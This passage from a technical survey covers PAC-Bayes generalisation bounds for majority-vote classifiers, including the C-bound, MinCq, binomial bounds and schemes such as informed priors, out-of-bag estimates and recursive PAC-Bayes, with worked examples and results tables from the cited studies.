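The factor-two bound uses only the mean of the error weight W, but the vote's risk also depends on how W spreads around that mean. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* (Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues, 2006) also used the variance of W. Its bound, later called the C-bound, can be far below the Gibbs risk. It can even approach zero when each voter is barely better than a coin toss, provided the voters' errors are sufficiently uncorrelated.

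### The C-bound

If the variance of W is known as well as its mean, the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality can give a tighter limit on the tail than Markov's inequality. For any a > 0,

P(W ≥ E[W] + a) ≤ Var(W)/(Var(W) + a²)

To derive the formula, let t ≥ 0. If W − E[W] ≥ a, then (W − E[W] + t)² ≥ (a + t)². Since (W − E[W] + t)² has mean Var(W) + t², Markov's inequality shows that the probability of W − E[W] ≥ a is at most (Var(W) + t²)/(a + t)². This ratio is smallest at t = Var(W)/a, which gives the formula.

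The vote errs only where W ≥ 1/2, so we set a = 1/2 − E[W]. This is positive when the Gibbs risk is below 1/2, and the C-bound follows:

R(MV_ρ) ≤ Var(W)/(Var(W) + (1/2 − E[W])²)

In the running example, Var(W) is 0.0259 and (1/2 − 0.175)² is 0.1056, so the C-bound is 0.197, compared with 0.35 for the factor-two bound and a true risk of 0.05 for the vote. Breiman's analysis of random forests had used the two-sided Chebyshev inequality, which gives the bound Var(W)/(1/2 − E[W])², or 0.245 here. That bound grows without limit as the Gibbs risk approaches 1/2, while the C-bound never exceeds 1.

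An equivalent form replaces the variance with the disagreement d, the probability that two voters drawn independently from ρ predict different labels. With two labels, they differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which on a given example has probability 2W(1 − W). The denominator of the C-bound is the mean of (1/2 − W)², which equals 1/4 − d/2. Substituting this gives the form in Germain and colleagues:

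R(MV_ρ) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(ρ))²/(1 − 2d)

In the running example d is 0.237, and 1 − 0.65²/0.526 is again 0.197. The bound falls when the voters become more accurate or disagree more. If a fraction p of the weight predicts one label for an input, two drawn voters disagree on that input with probability 2p(1 − p), whichever label is correct. A learner can therefore estimate d from unlabelled data.

The three voters from the first section, each with risk 0.3, show how the bound changes with disagreement. The factor-two bound is 0.60 in all four cases.

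| How the three voters err | Disagreement | C-bound | Risk of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| In pairs, on 15% of examples each | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Independently | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.216 |
| On separate examples | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Germain and colleagues proved that the C-bound is smaller than the factor-two bound exactly when the disagreement exceeds the Gibbs risk. More disagreement does not guarantee a better vote. For example, voters that err in pairs disagree more than voters that always err together, but their majority vote is worse.

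When the C-bound is the smaller of the two, no bound that uses only the mean and variance of W can improve on it. In the running example, the C-bound is 0.197. A different ensemble, with W exactly 1/2 on 19.7% of the examples and 0.095 on the rest, has the same mean and variance, and its vote errs on exactly that 19.7%.

The gain is largest when the ensemble has many voters. Lacasse and colleagues showed that the variance of W is the average covariance between the errors of two voters drawn from ρ. If m voters have equal weight and no two have positively correlated errors, the variance is at most 1/(4m). For independent voters of risk 0.4, the C-bound is 0.19 with 100 voters and 0.02 with 1,000, while the factor-two bound is 0.80 in both cases. Real voters learn from the same data, so their errors are usually positively correlated, and adding more voters stops helping once the covariance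 between different voters makes up most of the variance.

### Estimating the bound from the sample

The C-bound contains two unknown quantities, the Gibbs risk and the disagreement. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem already bounds the Gibbs risk. To bound the disagreement, Lacasse and colleagues applied the theorem to pairs of voters, with "the two members disagree" as the loss. The prior draws both members from π and the posterior draws both from ρ. As in the 2001 margin proof, each independent draw costs KL(ρ‖π), so the divergence is 2KL(ρ‖π). With the constant from Germain and colleagues, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all ρ:

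kl(d̂‖d) ≤ [2KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

Here d̂ is the disagreement on the sample. The same theorem covers the joint error e, which is the probability that both voters are wrong and equals the mean of W². The Gibbs risk is e + d/2.

The simplest empirical C-bound combines an upper limit on the Gibbs risk with a lower limit on the disagreement, giving each a failure probability of δ/2. This assumes the worst case for both at once, although the sample may make that combination very unlikely. A tighter version uses one theorem for the pair (d, e). Two drawn voters either disagree, err together or are right together, so the proof uses a distribution with three outcomes instead of two. With kl now the divergence between two such distributions, the theorem is

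kl(d̂, ê‖d, e) ≤ [2KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n + 2√n)/δ)]/n

The analyst then finds the largest C-bound among all pairs (d, e) that satisfy this inequality. This is easy because the C-bound is a concave function of d and e, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The 2006 version had a larger logarithmic term, ln[(n + 1)(n + 2)/(2δ)], which equals 20.7 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, compared with 12.2 in the newer version.

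The table applies these bounds to the running example, with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and KL = 2. The last two rows also use a million unlabelled examples to estimate the disagreement.

| Method | Certified risk of the vote |
|---|---|
| Twice the Gibbs bound | 0.385 |
| C-bound, Gibbs risk and disagreement bounded separately | 0.338 |
| C-bound, disagreement and joint error bounded together | 0.267 |
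| C-bound, Gibbs risk from the sample, disagreement from unlabelled data | 0.291 |
| C-bound, joint error from the sample, disagreement from unlabelled data | 0.259 |

All the C-bound versions approach 0.197 as the amount of data grows. They are more sensitive to the KL divergence than the factor-two bound, because drawing voters in pairs doubles the divergence. With KL = 100, the joint version rises to 0.47, about the same as the factor-two bound.

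With small samples, a PAC-Bayes version of the C-bound can be worse than twice the Gibbs bound. Germain and colleagues work through a case with 1,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5, a Gibbs risk of 0.30 on the sample and a disagreement of 0.40. Inserting the sample values into the C-bound formula gives 0.20. Twice the Gibbs bound is 0.746. Bounding the Gibbs risk and the disagreement jointly gives 0.679, or 0.660 with an additional limit on the joint error, but bounding them separately gives about 0.84. According to *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021), a version with separate bounds is close to 1 for small samples with a Gibbs risk near 1/2, even if the divergence is almost zero and the C-bound on the sample is low.

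### What happened during boosting

Lacasse and colleagues tested whether the C-bound tracks the vote's risk by running AdaBoost with decision stumps on 11 benchmark datasets. They trained on half of each dataset and measured everything on the other half. The C-bound was almost linearly related to the vote's risk, while the Gibbs risk and the variance of W showed no clear relation to it. Germain and colleagues repeated the experiment, recording the vote after every five rounds up to round 100, and found the same. Disagreement alone did not predict the risk either. Both experiments computed the C-bound from held-out labels, so they test how informative the formula is, not how tight a guarantee it gives.

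Germain and colleagues also used the C-bound to decide when to stop boosting, this time computing it on the training data. They ran AdaBoost for 1,000 rounds on 17 datasets, with at most 400 training examples each, and kept the vote from the round with the lowest C-bound. They compared this with four other stopping rules.

| Alternative rule | Probability that the C-bound rule is better | Sign test p-value |
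|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error | 91% | 0.05 |
| Lowest error on a validation set (10% of the data) | 86% | 0.23 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 57% | 0.60 |
| Always run 1,000 rounds | 90% | 0.02 |

The C-bound rule did about as well as cross-validation, though the results varied between datasets. Cross-validation is slower because it repeats the training. On Mushroom the C-bound rule stopped after 612 rounds with a test error of 1.0%, compared with 2.4% for cross-validation. On Glass it had a test error of 25.2%, while the rule based on training error had 19.6%.

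The guarantees did much worse. Both papers tracked the empirical bounds during a boosting run on Mushroom, trained on half of its 8,124 examples. After eight rounds every bound began to rise, even though the C-bound measured on held-out data kept falling. By then the voters disagreed on almost half of the examples, so the denominator 1 − 2d was close to zero. The numerator was also close to zero, so a small uncertainty in either one changed the ratio a great deal.

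Suppose the Gibbs risk is 0.45 and the disagreement is 0.49375. The C-bound is then 1 − 0.1²/0.0125 = 0.20. If we can only establish from the sample that the Gibbs risk is at most 0.46 and the disagreement at least 0.48875, the certified bound is 1 − 0.08²/0.0225 ≈ 0.72. Boosting tends to produce this kind of vote because its later voters are weak and disagree often.

Lacasse and colleagues argued that better estimation could not easily solve this problem. If B is an upper bound on the C-bound, rearranging the formula gives an upper bound on the Gibbs risk:

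R(ρ) ≤ 1/2 − ½√[(1 − 2d)(1 − B)]

A much better bound on the C-bound would therefore also improve the bound on the Gibbs risk, which is already tight. On the Mushroom dataset, their best C-bound implied a limit on the Gibbs risk only about 0.5% lower than the one from the PAC-Bayes theorem, so there was little room for improvement. They suggested using higher moments of W instead, but noted that the theorem for the k-th moment involves drawing k voters at a time, which multiplies the divergence by k.

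### MinCq: minimising the C-bound on the sample

An ensemble can also be trained by minimising the C-bound, which, unlike minimising the Gibbs bound, benefits from disagreement among the voters. *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to Quadratic Programs for Majority Votes* (Laviolette, Marchand and Roy, 2011) turned this idea into an algorithm, MinCq.

Minimising the C-bound on the training data without any constraint overfits. The solutions also tend to have a mean margin and a mean squared margin that are both close to zero. This makes the C-bound numerically unstable, because it is one minus the ratio (mean margin)²/(mean squared margin).

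MinCq constrains the weights to deal with overfitting. Its set contains m voters h_1, …, h_m and their negations, which always predict the opposite label. The weights of each voter and its negation must add up to 1/m, so no voter can have a weight above 1/m. Laviolette and colleagues call such a weighting quasi-uniform. The vote depends on the net weight w_i, which is the weight of h_i minus the weight of its negation and lies between −1/m and 1/m.

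This constraint alone does not exclude any majority vote. Multiplying all net weights by the same positive number changes neither the predictions nor the C-bound, so any vote fits within the limits if we scale its weights down far enough. MinCq therefore also fixes the mean margin at a chosen value μ > 0. With the mean fixed, minimising the C-bound means minimising the mean squared margin. In terms of the net weights, with labels y_j of +1 or −1, the problem is:

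- minimise (1/n) Σ_j [Σ_i w_i h_i(x_j)]²
- subject to (1/n) Σ_j y_j Σ_i w_i h_i(x_j) = μ
- and −1/m ≤ w_i ≤ 1/m for every i.

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve to optimality. Squaring the margin removes the labels, so they appear only in the constraint on μ.

The value of μ controls how freely the algorithm can fit the data. If μ is very small, the limits on the weights have no effect, and MinCq minimises the C-bound on the training data. As μ grows, more weights reach their limits. At the largest possible μ, each voter has weight 1/m if it beats guessing on the sample and −1/m if it does worse, so all voters have equal influence. Laviolette and colleagues chose μ by ten-fold cross-validation from nine values between 0.0001 and 0.05.

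They tested MinCq on 20 datasets. With decision stumps as voters, it had a lower test error than AdaBoost on 11 and a higher one on 6, not a significant difference (p = 0.17). They also used kernel functions as voters, each of which compares a new input with one training example and votes more strongly the closer the two are. This version beat a support vector machine with the same type of kernel on 11 datasets, lost on 3 and tied on 6 (p = 0.03). The table gives the test errors on five of the datasets.

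| Dataset | AdaBoost, stumps | MinCq, stumps | SVM, kernel | MinCq, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| Digits 2 and 3 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Ionosphere | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| Sonar | 0.231 | 0.144 | 0.163 | 0.135 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.357 | 0.344 | 0.081 | 0.017 |

On the tic-tac-toe dataset, the type of voter mattered far more than the algorithm that set the weights. All but two of the datasets had 500 or fewer training examples. A second version of MinCq, which uses unlabelled data to compute the mean squared margin, did less well. It had a lower error than a comparable support vector machine in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

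MinCq does not minimise a full generalisation bound. Laviolette and colleagues first tried to use the PAC-Bayes bounds on the C-bound as the training objective, without success. Germain and colleagues explain that the divergence has too much influence in these bounds compared with the C-bound on the sample, which keeps the learner too close to the prior.

Quasi-uniform weightings have their own guarantee, which contains no divergence. In the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem, the divergence is the price of moving from an average over π to an average over ρ. A voter and its negation deviate from their true margins by the same amount. Under a quasi-uniform ρ they also have the same combined weight as under a uniform π, so the two averages are equal and the step costs nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean margin and the true mean squared margin are then both within

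2√[ln(4√n/δ)/(2n)]

of their sample values, for all quasi-uniform ρ at once. For a given μ, the vote with the smallest mean squared margin on the sample also has the lowest bound of this kind.

This guarantee was of no practical use in the experiments. The bound is below 1 only if the mean margin exceeds the error term, which takes about 7,000 examples at μ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The largest training set had 4,062, so the bound was 1 on every dataset. Choosing μ by this bound would favour large values, which give a vote close to an equal one. Germain and colleagues extended the theorem to kernel voters, but the guarantee is slightly weaker for them because they depend on the training examples. Learning algorithms that directly minimise a valid bound on the C-bound appeared only in 2021.

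### The binomial bound: drawing several voters

Drawing more than one voter is another way to use more than the mean of W. The margin proofs of 1998 and 2001 approximated the vote with a random poll of N voters. Shawe-Taylor and Hardoon used repeated draws differently in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Of Maximum Entropy Classification* (2009), and Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues built learning algorithms on the same idea in *Learning with Randomized Majority Votes* (2010).

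Let N be odd, and draw N voters independently from ρ for each new example. On an example with error weight W, the number of wrong voters follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability W. Let b_N be the probability, averaged over examples, that more than half of the drawn voters are wrong. Where the vote errs, W is at least 1/2, so the majority of the drawn voters is wrong with probability at least 1/2. Hence

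R(MV_ρ) ≤ 2b_N

With N = 1 this is the factor-two bound. With N = 3, the probability that at least two voters are wrong is 3W² − 2W³, so the bound uses the second and third moments of W. In the running example this probability is 0.028 on the easy examples, 0.352 on the intermediate ones and 0.784 on those that the vote gets wrong. The average is 0.114, so the bound is 0.229. As N grows, b_N approaches the vote's true risk of 0.05 and the bound approaches 0.10. The factor of two remains because an example with W just above 1/2 counts as a full error of the vote, but a random poll errs on it only about half the time.

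The empirical version applies the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem to groups of N voters. Their divergence is N times KL(ρ‖π), so with b̂_N as the sample value,

kl(b̂_N‖b_N) ≤ [N · KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

A larger N brings the bound closer to the vote's risk but makes its estimate looser, as Bastian and colleagues also describe. The table shows this trade-off for the running example, with 10,000 examples and two values of the divergence.

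| Voters drawn, N | 2b_N | Certified risk, KL = 2 | Certified risk, KL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.385 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.264 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.167 | 0.213 | 0.54 |
| 41 | 0.129 | 0.205 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.106 | 0.224 | above 1 |

With the small divergence, about 40 voters is best, and the certified risk is 0.205, well below the joint C-bound's 0.267. With the large divergence, three voters are best. An analyst who compares several values of N on the same sample must divide δ among them, which adds the logarithm of the number of values to the numerator.

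Lacasse and colleagues (2010) trained ensembles by minimising a bound on the risk of such a randomised vote, in a form that is convex in the weights. The resulting votes generally compared well with AdaBoost's. Requiring the randomised vote to win by a positive margin, rather than by any margin, brought no significant advantage. Fixing N and minimising the risk on the sample was also enough, without the term that measures how evenly ρ spreads its weight. As with MinCq, the learner did well without the part of the bound needed for a guarantee. The choice of N may partly make up for the missing term, since a small N penalises votes that win by narrow margins.

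### More than two labels

The C-bound was a result for two labels. Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues (2017) extended it to more in *Risk Upper Bounds for General Ensemble Methods with an Application to Multiclass Classification*. They used the same multiclass margin as the boosting results of 1998, which compares the correct label with the strongest wrong one. The vote errs only if this margin is zero or negative, so the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality applies as before. If the mean margin is positive, the vote's risk is at most

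1 − (mean margin)²/(mean squared margin)

The multiclass form is harder to estimate. With two labels, the mean margin is an average over voters and the mean squared margin is an average over pairs of voters, so the PAC-Bayes theorems apply to both. With more labels, neither is an average of this kind, because which wrong label gets the most votes depends on all the voters' weights together. The squared margin also depends on which label is correct, so it can no longer be estimated from unlabelled data alone.

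The original form, with the mean and variance of W, avoids the first of these difficulties. Like the factor-two bound, it holds for any number of labels, and E[W²] is still the joint error. But the formula with disagreement does not carry over to more than two labels, because two voters can then both be wrong and still predict different labels. This raises the disagreement without making the vote any better, so the formula gives too low a value, which may be below the vote's true risk.

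The form with W also ignores votes that win without a majority of the weight. If every example has the 40/30/30 split from the first section, the margin is 0.1 everywhere and the margin form gives a bound of zero. But the Gibbs risk is 0.6, so the form with W gives no guarantee. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because with Q labels a correct label can win with just over 1/Q of the weight but is certain to win only with more than half.

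## 2006 to 2024: Training the voters and certifying the vote on the same data

All the bounds so far require the voters and the prior to be fixed before anyone sees the sample. Random forests and boosting break this condition because they build their trees from the sample. A fully grown tree makes almost no errors on the examples it learned from, so the empirical Gibbs risk on those examples would be close to zero whatever the true risk.

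One solution is a prior over every tree that the algorithm could build, but the divergence is then very large. If each split chooses among 20 features and 100 thresholds, a uniform prior over these choices adds ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6 to the divergence per split, or about 7,600 for a tree with 1,000 splits. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, the bound on the Gibbs risk is then 0.53, which is higher than the 0.5 risk of random guessing between two classes.

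Other methods evaluate each voter only on examples it was not trained on. As a result, the voters are weaker, the bound has a smaller n, or both.

### Learning the prior on part of the data

The simplest method uses an informed prior and splits the sample in two. The analyst trains the voters and chooses π on one part, then applies the PAC-Bayes theorem to the other. The posterior ρ may still depend on both parts. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to Ambroladze and colleagues, who presented it at a conference in 2006. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed it further in 2012, according to *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020).

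An informed prior usually lowers the divergence, but it also lowers n. The table shows the trade-off for an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.175, δ = 0.05 and a sample of 10,000 examples.

| Prior | Examples in the bound | KL(ρ‖π) | Certified Gibbs risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 10,000 | 100 | 0.235 |
| Learned on half the sample | 5,000 | 50 | 0.238 |
| Learned on half the sample | 5,000 | 10 | 0.209 |
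| Learned on half the sample | 5,000 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Fixed in advance | 10,000 | 2 | 0.193 |

Using half the sample to learn an informed prior helps only if that prior cuts the divergence by somewhat more than half. If the divergence is already as low as 2, no informed prior can make up for the lost examples.

The main gain for an ensemble is that its voters can now be trees. If boosting builds ten trees on the first 5,000 examples, the analyst can treat those trees as the whole set of voters, with a uniform prior. The divergence is then at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for any weighting, and the certified Gibbs risk is at most 0.200 at the same empirical risk. But the trees have learned from only half of the data, so they may be less accurate.

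Wu and colleagues note a further loss, since the bound depends on the number of examples left after learning the prior but not on the number used to learn it. A prior learned from 50 examples therefore has the same effect on the bound as one learned from 5,000 if both are equally close to ρ.

### Many small training sets

The split can differ between voters. In *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016) trained each of m voters on its own random subset of r examples and validated it on the other n − r. The training subsets may overlap, and so may the validation sets.

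The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem needs only a small change. The prior is now a weighting of the voters' indices, 1 to m, and does not depend on the data. Once we fix the r training examples of voter h, the voter is a fixed classifier and the other n − r examples are independent of it. Its exponential moment, computed with those n − r examples, is therefore at most 2√(n − r). The proof averages these moments over the prior rather than multiplying them, so the validation sets may overlap. The theorem then holds with validation errors in place of training errors and n − r in place of n.

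If r is small, the bound still uses nearly all the data. With r = 100 and n = 10,000, it uses 9,900 examples. The drawback is that each voter learns from only 1% of the data.

Thiemann and colleagues then chose the weights by minimising a bound. The kl form is inconvenient for this because it is not convex in ρ, so they relaxed it. Write C for KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ). The relaxation starts from the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which holds for q < p and turns the theorem into

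R(ρ) − R̂(ρ) ≤ √(2R(ρ)C/n)

For any λ > 0, the right-hand side is at most λR(ρ)/2 + C/(λn). Collecting the terms with R(ρ) gives the PAC-Bayes-λ inequality, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all ρ and all λ between 0 and 2 at once:

R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ)/(1 − λ/2) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/[λ(1 − λ/2)n]

The learner can tune λ on the same data without loosening the bound, because λ enters through an inequality that always holds. Some earlier bounds of this type, such as one by Catoni from 2007, hold only for a λ fixed in advance. At the best λ, the bound on the running example's Gibbs risk is 0.195, compared with 0.193 for the kl form.

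The bound is convex in ρ for fixed λ and convex in λ for fixed ρ, and both minimisers have a formula:

- for fixed λ, ρ(h) is proportional to π(h) exp(−λnR̂(h))
- for fixed ρ, λ = 2/(√(2nR̂(ρ)/C + 1) + 1)

The algorithm alternates between these two updates, and neither can increase the bound. It might still stop at a local minimum, because the bound is not convex in ρ and λ together. Thiemann and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the global minimum if few voters are mediocre. With 74 voters, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, their condition allows at most ten voters whose error exceeds the best voter's by between 0.02 and 8.3 percentage points. They also constructed a case with two local minima, but it has about 2.7 million voters, one of them perfect and the rest with 10% error. In their experiments the bound was always convex as a function of λ, even where the condition failed.

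The experiments used eight datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmarks, with 150 to 2,000 training examples each. The voters were support vector machines, most of them trained on at most d + 1 examples, where d is the number of features. The weighted vote matched or nearly matched a single support vector machine that used all the data and five-fold cross-validation, and it took far less time to train. The bound on the randomised classifier was tight. But the vote was only slightly more accurate than the randomised classifier, so combining the voters helped little. This tends to happen when each voter's weight falls exponentially with its own error.

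### Out-of-bag examples in random forests

Each tree in a random forest learns from a bootstrap sample, made of n draws with replacement from the n training examples. A given example is missing from the sample with probability about 1/e, so each tree leaves out about 37% of the data, called its out-of-bag examples. Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018), in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, used these examples to compute bounds for the standard algorithm without a separate held-out set.

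For the Gibbs risk, the argument is the same as for small training sets, with n replaced by the size of the smallest out-of-bag set. The C-bound also depends on the disagreement between pairs of trees. An example can be used to estimate this only if it is out-of-bag for both trees, which is the case for about 1/e², or 13.5%, of the data.

If the ten voters of the running example are the trees of a forest trained on 10,000 examples, the Gibbs risk is estimated from about 3,700 examples and the disagreement from about 1,350. All trees have equal weight, so the divergence from a uniform prior is zero. The factor-two bound is then 0.40, and the C-bound with separate estimates is 0.42. When both bounds could use all 10,000 examples, the C-bound was lower, at 0.338, and the factor-two bound was 0.385.

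Lorenzen and colleagues tested the bounds on 14 binary UCI datasets. They set aside half of each dataset for testing and trained 100 to 1,000 trees of unlimited depth on the rest. For comparison, they trained a smaller forest on half of the training data and computed a bound from its error on the other half, with KL = 0. The table shows results for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Test error, full forest | Factor-two bound | C-bound, separate estimates | C-bound, joint estimate | Test error, smaller forest | Held-out bound, smaller forest |
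|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.428 | 0.525 | 0.520 | 0.154 | 0.169 |
| Letters D and O | 0.045 | 0.216 | 0.391 | 0.530 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Letters O and Q | 0.051 | 0.288 | 0.491 | 0.605 | 0.059 | 0.119 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.088 | 0.627 | 0.847 | 0.934 | 0.142 | 0.221 |
| Breast cancer (WDBC) | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.696 | 0.945 | 0.063 | 0.102 |

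For the full forests, the factor-two bound was lower than both C-bounds on every dataset where any of the three was below 1. This is partly because the overlaps are small, which affects the joint version most because it estimates everything from them.

The remaining reason is that fully grown trees are accurate and tend to err on the same hard examples. The C-bound is the lower of the two bounds only if the disagreement exceeds the Gibbs risk, that is, if a second random tree errs less than half of the time when the first one does. On Adult, the certified Gibbs risk is 0.214 and the vote's test error is 0.152, so voting removes less than a third of the average tree's error.

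Lorenzen and colleagues also weakened the trees on two datasets by limiting their depth or by splitting on a random feature. The joint C-bound became lower than the factor-two bound only with a separate validation set and random features, which made the trees disagree more. Shallow trees that split on the best feature were weak but nearly identical, so the C-bounds stayed loose.

Using the bounds to choose the weights did not improve the forests. Minimising the PAC-Bayes-λ bound put most of the weight on a few trees. This lowered the bounds, but the test error rose on four of seven datasets, such as from 0.152 to 0.170 on Adult, and fell only on tic-tac-toe. Minimising a version of the C-bound with quasi-uniform weights, as in MinCq, left the forests almost unchanged, because nearly every tree was better than its negation and so received the maximum weight.

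Practitioners usually estimate a forest's error another way, by taking a vote on each training example among only the trees trained without it. Lorenzen and colleagues note that this estimate is accurate in practice. The PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover it, because a different set of trees votes on each example and those trees were trained on other examples in the same data.

### Two halves that certify each other

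With an informed prior, half of the data never trains a voter. Cross-bounding uses both halves for both purposes. The analyst trains one set of voters on half A and another on half B, then applies the theorem to the voters from A with the examples in B, and the other way round. If each application has a failure probability of δ/2, the convexity of kl gives a bound on the average of the two Gibbs risks:

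kl(average empirical risk‖average true risk) ≤ [KL_A + KL_B + 2 ln(4√(n/2)/δ)]/n

Here KL_A and KL_B are the divergences for the two sets of voters. In *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this form with a smaller logarithmic term and called it a cross-bounding certificate. They applied it to random forests, with trees trained on each half of the data and voting weights drawn at random.

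The denominator is n again, but the numerator now contains two divergences and two logarithmic terms. For two forests with equal weights and an average empirical Gibbs risk of 0.175 on 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.198, compared with 0.197 from holding out a single half. Cross-bounding adds a second set of trees, so every example helps train part of the ensemble.

The certificate covers the Gibbs risk of the merged ensemble, in which each half's voters share half the weight. Doubling it gives a bound on the risk of the merged vote. The certificate does not cover an ensemble that the analyst later retrains on all the data. Either forest alone could have a Gibbs risk up to twice the certified average. No example lies outside the training sets of both a tree from A and a tree from B, so there is no held-out data for estimating how often these two trees err together. A bound that relies on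 pairs of voters therefore cannot be tightened by disagreement between the halves.

Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, learned one posterior on all the data and a separate prior on each half. The complexity term is the sum of the two divergences between the posterior and these priors, which is small if the learning algorithm gives similar results on half of the data and on all of it. This works for distributions that cover a whole continuous space of classifiers, such as Gaussian weights for a linear classifier. It fails for a list of trees because a tree trained on all the data generally has zero weight under a prior that covers only the trees from one half, which makes the divergence infinite.

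Mhammedi and colleagues also used each half to train a reference classifier h*. They split the Gibbs risk into two parts:

R(ρ) = [R(ρ) − R(h*)] + R(h*)

The difference in brackets is called the excess loss. The bound on R(h*) has no divergence term, since h* is a single classifier that does not depend on the other half. The bound on the excess loss does have one, but the excess loss varies little from example to example if the posterior's voters mostly err on the same examples as h*. If a voter and h* differ in correctness on only 2% of the examples, the variance of the difference is at most 0.02. An ordinary loss with mean 0.175 has variance 0.144, so the uncertainty in the estimate is about 2.7 times smaller for the excess loss.

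In experiments with randomised linear classifiers on eight UCI datasets, their bound was lower than the kl bound on six. On Adult, with 24,130 training examples, their bound was 0.195 and the kl bound was 0.234, while the underlying classifier had a test error of 0.168. On Haberman, with 244 examples, their bound was higher, at 0.521 against 0.411, because training on half of such a small sample gives quite a different classifier from training on all of it. The kl bound used a prior fixed in advance, so the informed priors may account for some of the gain.

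### Updating the prior in stages

Wu and colleagues took the excess loss further. Their method, recursive PAC-Bayes, compares the posterior with the prior itself instead of with a single classifier, and scales down the prior's risk by a factor γ:

R(ρ) = [R(ρ) − γR(π)] + γR(π)

Suppose the analyst learns π on a part S₁ of the sample and keeps S₂ for the final stage. The last term, R(π), is a Gibbs risk, and π is a posterior relative to an earlier prior π₀ fixed in advance. Because a posterior may depend on the data in the bound, the analyst can bound R(π) with all n examples, including those in S₁. Only the excess loss in brackets must be bounded with examples not used to learn π, which are those in S₂. With an ordinary informed prior, the analyst would compute the whole bound on S₂ alone.

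The same step can be repeated. The analyst splits the sample into T parts and learns a sequence of distributions π₁, …, π_T, where π_t may use only parts 1 to t and π_T is the final posterior. If E_t is the bound on the excess loss at stage t, computed on parts t to T, and B_t is the bound on the risk of π_t, then

B_t = E_t + γB_{t−1}

With γ = 1/2 and eight stages, the first stage's bound has a weight of only 1/128 in the final result, so it matters little if that bound is loose. The factor γ must not depend on the data that the stage adds. The excess loss takes four values rather than two, so the kl theorem is loose for it, and Wu and colleagues used the split-kl inequality instead.

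The experiments tested the method on randomised neural networks, which draw their weights from a Gaussian distribution for each prediction, and included no majority votes. The data were MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing, each with 60,000 training examples. The methods with an informed prior learned it from half of the data.

| Method | MNIST, test error | MNIST, bound | Fashion-MNIST, test error | Fashion-MNIST, bound |
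|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed in advance | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Informed prior and excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

The informed prior alone lowered the bound but made the classifier worse. With two stages, recursion gave a better classifier than the excess-loss method but a looser bound, because its bound includes half of the loose first-stage bound. With eight stages, recursion gave both a better classifier and a tighter bound. The first part of the data had 469 examples and the last had 30,000. On MNIST the bound fell from 0.612 after the first stage to 0.158 after the last, and the divergence per example fell from 0.031 in the second stage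 to 0.0006 in the last. The errors are high for MNIST, where small networks with fixed weights typically err on 1% to 2% of the test images.

The gain would probably be smaller for a forest, because recursion helps most when the divergence is large, and the divergence from a uniform prior over 100 trees is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Later stages also cannot add new trees, since the previous distribution gives them zero weight.

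### The case for holding out data

The alternative to all of these schemes is a plain test set. For the vote of the running example, with 5% errors on 10,000 new examples, the PAC-Bayes theorem with KL = 0 gave a limit of 0.059. The kl inequality for a single fixed classifier lowers this to 0.0555, because its right-hand side is ln(1/δ)/n, without the ln(2√n) term. Even 1,000 held-out examples with the same error rate give 0.069. The best bound for this vote in the earlier sections, obtained by drawing 41 voters at a time, is 0.205.

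An analyst can also use the 10,000 test examples to choose among 1,000 weightings fixed beforehand, and a union bound then raises the limit only from 0.0555 to 0.060. The PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every weighting at once, which helps when a learner searches over all of them. But in the random-forest experiments, weights chosen this way mostly made the vote worse.

Lorenzen and colleagues' results support the objection. The held-out bound was lower than every PAC-Bayes bound on all 14 datasets. However, the smaller forest had a higher test error than the full one on 11 datasets, the same error on two and a lower error on one. The increase in error was greatest where data were scarce. On tic-tac-toe, which has 958 examples, the test error was 0.142 for the smaller forest and 0.088 for the full one.

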